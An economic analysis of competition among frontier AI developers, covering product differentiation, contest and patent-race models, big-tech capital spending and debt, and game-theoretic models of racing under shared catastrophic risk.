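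In 2024 this was a fair description of the market. Korinek and Vipra noted that the leading models were close substitutes. In blind comparisons, people would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. By the first half of 2026, however, Anthropic spent less than a fifth of its revenue on the compute needed to serve customers. Such a wide margin would not last long if customers saw rival models as identical and rivals had spare capacity. Compute was scarce, so some of the margin may disappear when supply catches up.

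Open-weight models come closer to the textbook case, because any cloud company can download the same file and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies offering some of these models, with strong pressure on prices. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they made up less than 30% of the tokens customers bought in 2025. Customers evidently saw other advantages in closed models. Inertia is unlikely to be the main reason they paid more, since many of these sales were on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. But the premium may not last, as the closed models of the four leading US developers had fallen to 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026.

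*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) explains these choices with two kinds of difference between products. On vertical differences, such as accuracy, everyone ranks the products in the same order. Horizontal differences are matters of taste or purpose, so customers prefer different models even at the same price. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude remained more popular in the two large coding applications Fradkin examined. Programmers may have valued qualities the test did not measure, or their tools may have worked better with Claude.

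Horizontal differences affect the number of firms because no developer can expect to always have the best model. If models differed only in quality, a developer that fell behind would soon have to sell at close to cost. If models also suit different people and purposes, that developer can keep some customers at a profitable price while it works on its next model. Taboga describes many such differences, including speed, the ability to handle images or sound, writing style, and how cautious a model is when instructions are unclear. Companies also differ in the tools they build around their models and in their legal guarantees about security and data handling.

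The essay *Up the Stack*, however, calls models largely undifferentiated and switching costs low, which would make it hard to earn high profits from selling answers alone. Fradkin's evidence covers only three months and three releases on one marketplace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly took users from its own predecessor but not from competing models, which suggests a loyal group of customers. Zhang and colleagues studied a much longer period and found that most of the share a model loses goes to newer models from other companies.

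Share prices after the release of Kimi K3 suggest that investors expected the new model to do most harm to the companies with the closest substitutes. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Z.ai fell by 35% and those in MiniMax by 17%. Both companies sold similar models and had few other products. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models but have large businesses in other fields, fell by about 1%. Futures contracts tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Taboga warns that the release may not have caused these losses, because there was also news of war and a general fall in semiconductor shares on the same days. The large gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is harder to explain by general market news, since both are Chinese companies that publish their models.

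## Why competition among a few firms raises spending

A developer with no rivals would improve its model only as far as doing so brought in more business. If it had a close rival, it would also spend to win the rival's customers and avoid losing its own. Economists model this rivalry as a contest in which every entrant pays for its effort but only the winner, or the best placed, gets the prize. In these models, two firms are enough to push spending very high.

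### Spending to win a prize

The standard contest model comes from *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a 1980 essay by the economist Gordon Tullock about groups that lobby for government favours. It works like a lottery. A firm that buys a quarter of the tickets wins a quarter of the time, and nobody gets back the price of a losing ticket. If the prize is worth V, a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, the firm's expected profit is

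V × x/(x + Y) − x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

With n equal firms, each one's rivals spend Y = (n − 1)x. Putting this into the condition gives

spending per firm = V(n − 1)/n²

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

The table uses a prize of $1,000 billion. All amounts are in billions of dollars and cover the whole contest, not one year.

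| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each | All spend together if only a fifth of the prize depends on winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 | 150 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 | 180 |

A lone firm spends nothing because the model includes only what firms spend to beat each other, not the cost of making the product. Adding a second firm raises total spending the most, from zero to half the prize. Going from four firms to ten adds only $150 billion to the total, and each firm spends less.

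Two firms that each spent $25 billion would have the same even chance of winning as two that each spent $250 billion, and would keep far more of the prize. But if one firm stopped at $25 billion, the other would do best by spending about $133 billion, which would give it an 84% chance of winning. The first firm would then want to spend more too, and so on until both reached $250 billion. Once a firm's rivals together spend more than a quarter of the prize, though, further increases by them make it cut back, because its last dollars of spending no longer raise its chance of winning enough to be worth the money.

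The last column of the table is closer to AI, where many customers do not need the best model and others prefer a particular one because it suits their taste or purpose. If only a share s of the prize depends on winning, and firms receive the rest however much they spend, sV replaces V in the formulas and spending falls in proportion. Four firms would spend $375 billion if half of the prize were at stake and $150 billion if a fifth were. Contest spending can therefore be large even if no firm will ever take over the market, provided the market is large enough.

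Spending also depends on how reliably the biggest spender wins. In Tullock's lottery, a firm that outspends its rival two to one still loses a third of the time. If the biggest spender always won, equal firms would together spend, on average, the full value of the prize, even if there were only two. AI is somewhere in between. According to scaling laws, more compute is likely to produce a better model, but a rival with a better training method can still win with less.

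### Racing to be first

Tullock's model leaves out timing, which matters in a patent race because the first firm to succeed gets the prize. Firms therefore spend money to finish sooner. The two best-known models of patent races lead to opposite conclusions about whether a firm spends more when it has more rivals.

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. With more rivals, another firm is more likely to finish first, so the same payment brings a smaller chance of winning and each firm spends less. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde replied in 1980 with a model in which firms pay every year until one of them wins. In that model, each firm spends more per year when it has more rivals. Extra rivals shorten the race, so a firm that raises its annual budget by $1 billion expects to pay the increase for fewer years.

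An example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the interest rate is 5%, and spending $10 billion gives a firm a success rate of 20% a year. Suppose also that quadrupling the spending doubles that rate. In Loury's version the $10 billion is a single payment, while in Lee and Wilde's the firm pays it every year.

| Firms | Loury: single payment by each firm | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending by each firm | Lee and Wilde: expected total by each firm |
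|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.4 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 4 | $9.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 10 | $4.4 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.7 billion |

With ten firms, Lee and Wilde's race lasts about six months on average, compared with about three and a half years with two. Each firm spends more per year but less over the whole race. In both versions, adding firms raises their combined spending and brings the discovery sooner.

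AI developers face both kinds of cost. Salaries and short rentals of compute resemble Lee and Wilde's yearly payments, since a firm can stop paying them. Data centres and contracts that a firm cannot cancel resemble Loury's single payment. AI fits neither economic model perfectly, because there is no patent on a good AI model, the loser can usually sell something similar, and a new race begins with the next generation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on this literature, separates the contest's effect on developers' speed from the effects of impatience and shared danger.

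Competition does not raise spending in every model. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, two developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can lower what each earns from additional capability, so a dominant developer may have the stronger reason to expand its compute. As in the price war between identical models, catching up is a poor investment if the firm must then sell at cost. Competition raises spending only if the firm that gets ahead, or keeps up, can expect some profit afterwards.

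### Incumbents and challengers

A firm that already earns good profits might be expected to spend less on replacing its own product. Economists call this the replacement effect, and Kenneth Arrow described it in the same 1962 paper in which he explained why markets underfund research.

Suppose an incumbent earns $60 billion from its current product, and a new product would raise that to $100 billion. The incumbent gains $40 billion by developing it. If a challenger developed it instead, the two would share the market, with the challenger earning $50 billion and the incumbent $30 billion. The challenger gains $50 billion and so has more reason to try.

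Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that an incumbent about to lose its present profits to a challenger should compare what it would earn by moving first with what it would earn if the challenger did. In the example, the incumbent ends up with $100 billion if it moves first and $30 billion if it does not, so it stands to gain $70 billion and will outbid the challenger. The incumbent has this advantage whenever one firm alone would earn more than two competing firms combined. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that the challenger can have the advantage when success is uncertain and the new product would wipe out the old one. The incumbent may then prefer to delay, because it keeps collecting its old profits until someone succeeds.

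Google's history fits both arguments at different times. It published the Transformer in 2017, but OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot. A chatbot that answers questions directly threatens a company that sells advertising beside search results, so Google had something to lose by moving first. After ChatGPT's release, Google could no longer leave things as they were. The threat remains. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported that investors feared AI was hurting the search business. The replacement effect is only one possible reason for Google's slow start, since large companies also hesitate to release unreliable products under a famous name.

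The companies that sell models have much less to protect by delaying new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data, about four-fifths of the share that an ageing model lost went to other companies' newer models, and only between a tenth and a third went to the developer's own. A developer that holds back a new model to protect an old one will therefore lose most of those customers to competitors anyway. Gilbert and Newbery described this situation.

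### Close rivals

How hard firms compete also depends on how far one is ahead of the other. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races with several steps. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

In a simple example of such a race, each round is a Tullock lottery. Two firms compete for $1,000 billion, which goes to the first to win two rounds. If each firm has won one round, the next round decides the winner, so each spends $250 billion on it, as in the first table, and expects a profit of $250 billion.

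A firm that leads by one win gets $1,000 billion if it wins the next round. If it loses, the two firms are level, a position worth $250 billion to each, so the leader has $750 billion at stake. The follower has only $250 billion at stake, the difference between drawing level and losing the race. A firm with stake A facing a rival with stake B spends A²B/(A + B)², and the rival spends AB²/(A + B)².

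| State of the race | Spending in the next round, in billions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No wins yet | 164 and 164 | 328 |
| One firm ahead by one win | 141 (leader) and 47 (follower) | 188 |
| One win each | 250 and 250 | 500 |

The follower cuts its spending because it would need two wins in a row, and the leader can then spend less too. Spending is highest when the firms are level and close to the end.

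OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than they used to be. Anthropic's revenue was a fraction of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 but had overtaken it by the summer of 2026, and its compute spending is also growing faster, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The theory predicts heavy spending from both at this stage, though they may also be spending more simply because their revenue has grown so fast that they can afford to.

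### What the largest firms are spending

The four technology companies that own most of the data centres spend the most. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars. He does not list Microsoft's growth rate, but it can be calculated from the other numbers.

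| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Amazon's total covers robots and satellites as well as warehouses. Accounting choices also affect the figures. Microsoft's 30% includes equipment it acquires through long leases, while its cash purchases alone more than doubled.

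Higher prices also account for some of the growth in spending. In July, Amazon raised its planned spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was more expensive memory chips, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). An increase of that kind buys no additional compute, and it is evidence of rivalry or demand only in that many companies wanted the same chips.

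*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that in 2023 the leading technology companies began to spend a markedly larger share of their revenue on long-lived assets. Most other large American firms rent AI from these companies, so their own capital expenditure has little connection with how much AI they use. The timing fits a race set off by ChatGPT, but it fits a rise in demand equally well, since ChatGPT also showed that people wanted the product.

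### What executives have said

Two chief executives have explained their reasoning in terms that sound like contest theory. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for Google than the risk of investing too much. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate. But he saw a higher risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived early.

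The reasoning is sound if the losses really are that lopsided. Suppose that a company would lose $60 billion by building data centres it turned out not to need, and $300 billion in future profit by not having them when it did. It should build if the probability p of needing them satisfies

p × 300 > (1 − p) × 60

which is true whenever p is above one in six. A company can rationally build something it will probably not need. Pichai pointed out that Google could put spare capacity to other uses, which makes the cost of building too much smaller and the required probability lower still.

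These statements do not prove that rivalry causes the spending. The $300 billion might be profit that rivals would take, or it might be business that nobody would serve. Executives also have to justify their budgets to shareholders, and their justifications change. In October 2025, Alphabet raised its spending plan for that year to $91–93 billion, after spending $52.5 billion in 2024. By then, Pichai was saying that the company was investing "to meet customer demand", according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025).

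### Whether spending simply follows demand

Demand for cloud services has grown. Amazon (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rose 39% in a year to $46.0 billion. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and Google Cloud's more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Together the three took in about $110 billion in the quarter, at least 55% more than a year before.

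All three companies also say they are short of capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Jassy said that customers were taking up AI chips almost as fast as Amazon could install them (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The evidence for Google Cloud comes more from its financial results than from statements. Its revenue doubled, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%.

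The three companies' capital expenditure grew by about 85% in the same year, much faster than their cloud revenue. Rising demand can produce this pattern even without a race between companies. A company buys equipment to serve additional customers, so its purchases depend on how fast it expects revenue to grow. If each dollar of yearly revenue needs $3 of equipment, a cloud business with $100 billion of revenue must buy $60 billion of equipment to grow by 20% and $120 billion to grow by 40%. Faster expected growth can therefore double capital expenditure before revenue rises.

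Amazon's figures allow a rough check of whether demand alone could justify the spending. AWS has annualized revenue of $184 billion, and Amazon expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% would add about $74 billion in the first year. Fitzgerald puts AWS's capital expenditure at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, or about $204 billion a year, which is roughly $2.80 for each additional dollar of yearly revenue. AWS keeps about 39 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit after depreciation. If new business is as profitable as existing business, the investment would earn about 14% a year before tax.

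A company could reasonably accept that return even if it weren't worried about rivals. But if AWS grew by only 20%, the same spending would earn about 7%, and AI customers may be less profitable than earlier ones. Demand can justify Amazon's spending only if AWS grows as fast as Amazon predicts.

Revenue at the model companies has grown faster still. You and Bye estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026, and reached $105 billion by August. Very few technology companies with over $1 billion of revenue have doubled it in a year, and these two together more than tripled theirs in eight months.

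The revenue estimates rely on press reports with uncertain dates. OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud companies differently. OpenAI records only its own cut, while Anthropic records the full price, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. There are also faint signs that growth is slowing, since the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again.

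You and Bye suspect that much of the jump came from programming agents, which became good enough for many more tasks in late 2025. If so, the revenue depended on compute that developers had paid for before they knew how well it would sell. The companies' plans support this order of events. In January 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion, the four large companies already planned to spend at least $640 billion that year. They have since added only about $90 billion, part of it to cover higher memory prices. Most of the 2026 spending was therefore based on expected demand rather than past sales.

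### Customers who are also in the race

Demand for cloud computing is hard to separate from rivalry among AI developers because the developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon or Google to train a model meant to beat OpenAI's, its rivalry with OpenAI creates the demand that the cloud company is responding to.

Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter equaled about 9% of the three clouds' combined revenue, although some of that spending went elsewhere. Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and training, where the desire to beat or match rivals plausibly affects spending most.

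As evidence of demand, orders for future capacity have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026) reports that Microsoft's unfulfilled contracts with business customers reached $677 billion in September, up 73% in a year. But a few model companies can account for much of the industry's backlog. Anthropic alone has $630 billion of infrastructure contracts. New orders are also uneven. Microsoft's commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, when it had signed one very large Azure contract, according to 格隆汇 (Gelonghui), in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

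The cloud companies also own parts of these customers. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in its second-quarter results, mainly because its investments in Anthropic rose in value. Such a stake gives a cloud company a reason, besides the fees it collects, to build computing capacity for the customer.

Anthropic's own accounts suggest that customers now fund much more of its spending than they did. Compute cost the company about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about 55 cents in the first half of 2026, though the two figures may have been calculated differently. Investors had to cover the shortfall in 2025, as one would expect if the spending was mainly an attempt to win future business. In the first half of 2026, revenue could have covered the cost of compute. Demand therefore explains Anthropic's current spending better than its earlier spending,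 but it does not explain why the company put so much of the money into its next models.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that spending will rise when the market grows. In Tullock's model, total spending is proportional to the value of the prize, V, so better prospects for AI raise spending even if the number of rivals and how intensely they compete stay the same. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where their predictions differ.

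| Event | If rivalry drives spending | If demand drives spending |
|---|---|---|
| A rival leaves the market | The industry's total spending falls | Other firms build more to serve its customers, and the total changes little |
| A rival raises its budget while a firm's own orders stay the same | The firm raises its budget too | The firm keeps to its plan |
| A firm's orders fall while its rivals keep building | The firm keeps building | The firm cuts back |
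| New data centres open | Firms use much of the capacity to train their own models, or leave it idle | Customers fill it at profitable prices |

The first of these events has not yet happened among the biggest spenders. These companies announce their budgets publicly, but usually within days of one another and after the same news about demand, so it is hard to tell whether one company is reacting to another.

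Meta is the most useful comparison so far because the scale of its spending can be explained by fear of falling behind but not by existing sales. Unlike the other three, it does not have a large cloud business with customers waiting for capacity, yet its capital expenditure rose by 80%, close to the group's 84%. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew by 26%, costs grew by 68% and operating income fell by 37%. In the same quarter it launched Muse, which includes what Zuckerberg called the company's first frontier model. Meta expects Muse to become profitable only after the company has cut the cost of running it and revenue has grown.

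Even Meta's spending may not be due to rivalry alone. AI also improves its advertising business, which funded most of the expansion, and a company with no rivals might still have built Muse in the hope of creating a new market. The evidence that rivalry raises spending is strongest for Meta and for the developers' training budgets, and weakest for the capacity that cloud companies rent to ordinary businesses, which full data centres and healthy margins are enough to explain. Nobody has published a reliable split of the $720–740 billion between these uses.

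### Cash flow and debt

The big technology companies used to pay for all this out of income and have a great deal left over. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow, the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

Amazon has the largest shortfall. Its operations generated $168.3 billion over the twelve months to September, 29% more than in the previous twelve, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, and the company borrowed to cover the difference. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later, and its quarterly interest bill more than tripled to $1.7 billion, according to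 *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, an article by 董 (Dong) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company could fund its plan.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has relied more on its shareholders. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, 21% more than the cash from its operations. It raised another $28.7 billion from notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion from shares, and bought back no stock, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Other factors caused part of the strain that quarter, including a European fine and a stock of AI chip systems that Google was preparing to sell. Meta's shortfall was small, at $2.12 billion,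 according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

Borrowing on this scale gives outside investors influence over how much the companies spend. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7% after its own. Microsoft's rose about 4% in late trading after it reported faster Azure growth than expected and capital expenditure below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Its spending was lower because suppliers delivered capacity late. Weak search and advertising results also hurt Alphabet and Amazon, so investors were not reacting to AI spending alone.

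Shareholders cannot stop the spending quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to increase significantly in 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies together will probably spend a trillion dollars.

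## Why firms that would rather slow down keep racing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but thought there was little chance of "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by holding back together but neither will do so alone.

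Amodei's "they" included more than other American companies. Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* gives a fuller version of his answer, in which he blames "geopolitical adversaries" who were building the same technology at a similar pace.

### A private gain and a shared danger

A developer that moves faster than its rivals keeps most of the benefit, but if moving faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, everyone shares the danger. The contests in the previous section offered private gain without this shared danger. A leaked version of Anthropic's prospectus described both, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

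Suppose two firms are each worth $100 billion if both go slowly, and a firm racing alone takes $30 billion from the other. Racing also creates some chance of a disaster that destroys both firms, and that chance is the same whether one firm races or both do. The table shows one firm's expected value, in billions of dollars.

| | 10% chance of disaster | 30% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 100 | 100 |
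| It races, its rival goes slowly | 117 | 91 |
| It goes slowly, its rival races | 63 | 49 |
| Both race | 90 | 70 |

At 10%, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 90 instead of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to go slowly would need enforcement because each firm would gain by breaking it. At 30%, a firm should go slowly if its rival does and race if its rival races. Each firm would then keep an agreement willingly if it was confident that the other would too. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos are consistent with either case.

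*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the prisoner's dilemma describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one side decides to race, its opponents become more likely to race too.

### Cutting safety to win

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, each developer decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest developer wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. A developer that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which gives the others a reason to cut safety too.

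*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model of the same kind. With n equal firms, each can expect

payoff = S/n + (1 − e) × S × (n − 1)/n

where S is the expected level of safety and e measures how much worse it is for a firm if a rival wins safely than if it wins itself. If e is zero, a firm does not care who wins and has no reason to take risks. If e is one, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. A windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, would narrow the difference between winning and losing.

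Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grew as developers learned more about one another's capabilities. But developers in their model decide only once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down.

### When firms stop

That response is central to the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The rate at which disaster strikes rises with the technology of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

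A firm keeps advancing its technology as long as doing so raises its profit at a faster rate than the rate of disaster. In one example, progress raises profit at a rate of 30% even if nobody competes for customers, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percentage points. The disaster rate starts at 20% and climbs. The firms would stop when it reached 30% if they weren't competing for customers, but competition may keep them going until it reaches 80%, and by then the technology is more than three times as advanced.

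If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past 80%. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have nothing to gain by continuing alone. Competition takes the technology well beyond where a monopolist would stop, but not to disaster.

This changes when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first is stuck with older technology while its rival, unaware, keeps advancing and adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, both firms can rationally race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, both always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot. As the delay shrinks, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

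### How trust changes the effect of monitoring

Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish three ranges of trust. With little trust, both firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, racing forever becomes unlikely.

Better monitoring does not always help. It makes stopping first safer, because a reasonable rival follows sooner, but it also makes it less risky to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Time is measured in units over which two racing firms would have one disaster on average.

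| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Both race forever |
| Less than 0.56 | Both can stop at once, and racing forever becomes less likely as news speeds up |

Shortening the delay from three units to one therefore makes things worse in this example, because it removes the chance that both firms stop together. Even with instant news, two reasonable firms could have up to a 30% chance of racing forever. The exact figures depend on invented parameters, but modestly better monitoring could plausibly backfire between companies that distrust each other.

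The assumption that danger ends when development stops also matters a good deal. Fudenberg and Koh consider what would happen if finished technology stayed dangerous. They describe a firm under a severe permanent threat as having "nothing left to lose". It has less future profit to protect, so uniformly higher danger would prolong the race.

### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Two months later the same economists published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Pacing means keeping capability level with safety.

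Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and λ the danger the firms face if they race. The outcome depends on where λ falls:

λ < (1 − g)(α − β): the firms race

(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ ≤ (1 − g)α: they may either race or pace

λ > (1 − g)α: pacing can last, and constant racing cannot

In the lowest range, both firms would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would prefer that both slow down. The middle range is closest to the situation the executives describe. In one example there, two level firms that race forever each earn 14% less than if both had paced. Yet both keep racing, because a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival races on earns 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

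Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can build up a lead before anyone finds out. A longer lag before discovery allows a larger lead, so in the middle range of danger, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. With the parameters of the same example and a constant danger whenever capability is ahead of safety, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.0. Cooperation requires more openness when the technology is less dangerous, since pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 time units if the danger is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6.

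Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the lag, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives the non-profit METR as an example. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, but it can ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delayed report does little to reassure a rival, even if the evaluator saw the new model early.

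### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much faster AI companies would go if they raced than if they followed a common rule. Its economic model covers a hypothetical period in which AI speeds up AI research. The period begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each divide their compute among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers.

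| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Calculated: no contest for a prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Calculated: common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Calculated: common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months is a result that depends on those judgements. In that case, capability research would nearly halt, since the labs would devote less than a thousandth of their compute to it.

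A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. With N labs, it is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the loss from waiting a month, 0.25%. Each lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates, which triples this term to 0.75%. The contest adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. In that contest, the winner gets half of the industry's value (π = 0.5), and κ (0.075) measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. Under a common rule the hurdle is just 0.25%, because the labs count the whole danger and nobody can gain a lead by hurrying.

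The contest makes up so much of the total because of how Gan set κ. If labs put half their compute into capability research, one more month of delay would reduce the danger by 8.3%, but in the scenario they refuse it. Impatience and indifference to other labs' losses explain only 0.75%, so the contest must account for the rest. This is a reasonable inference from the scenario, but it does not measure how competitive real companies are.

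The share of the difference in catastrophe risk that comes from the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If labs already count the full danger, removing the contest closes only the last 39%. The average is 65%. Neither percentage is the true share, because the contest and labs' failure to count the full danger strengthen each other.

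In the model, slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If the research taught nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow development. People who doubt that safety research can progress without more capable models to study therefore have good reason to doubt the 69-month figure.

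One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it adopts the rule's pace, the other two labs cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

### Whether more firms make the race more dangerous

Adding labs makes the race faster in Gan's main version of the model. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. Each lab brings its own compute, so adding one increases research as well as competition. If every extra lab also adds its own danger, labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

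*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the two effects by keeping the industry's resources fixed. Splitting those resources among more firms still raises the danger, because each firm moves some of its share from safety to speed. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". Racing at an expected loss can be rational because a firm that drops out gives up its chance at the prize but still faces the danger its rivals create.

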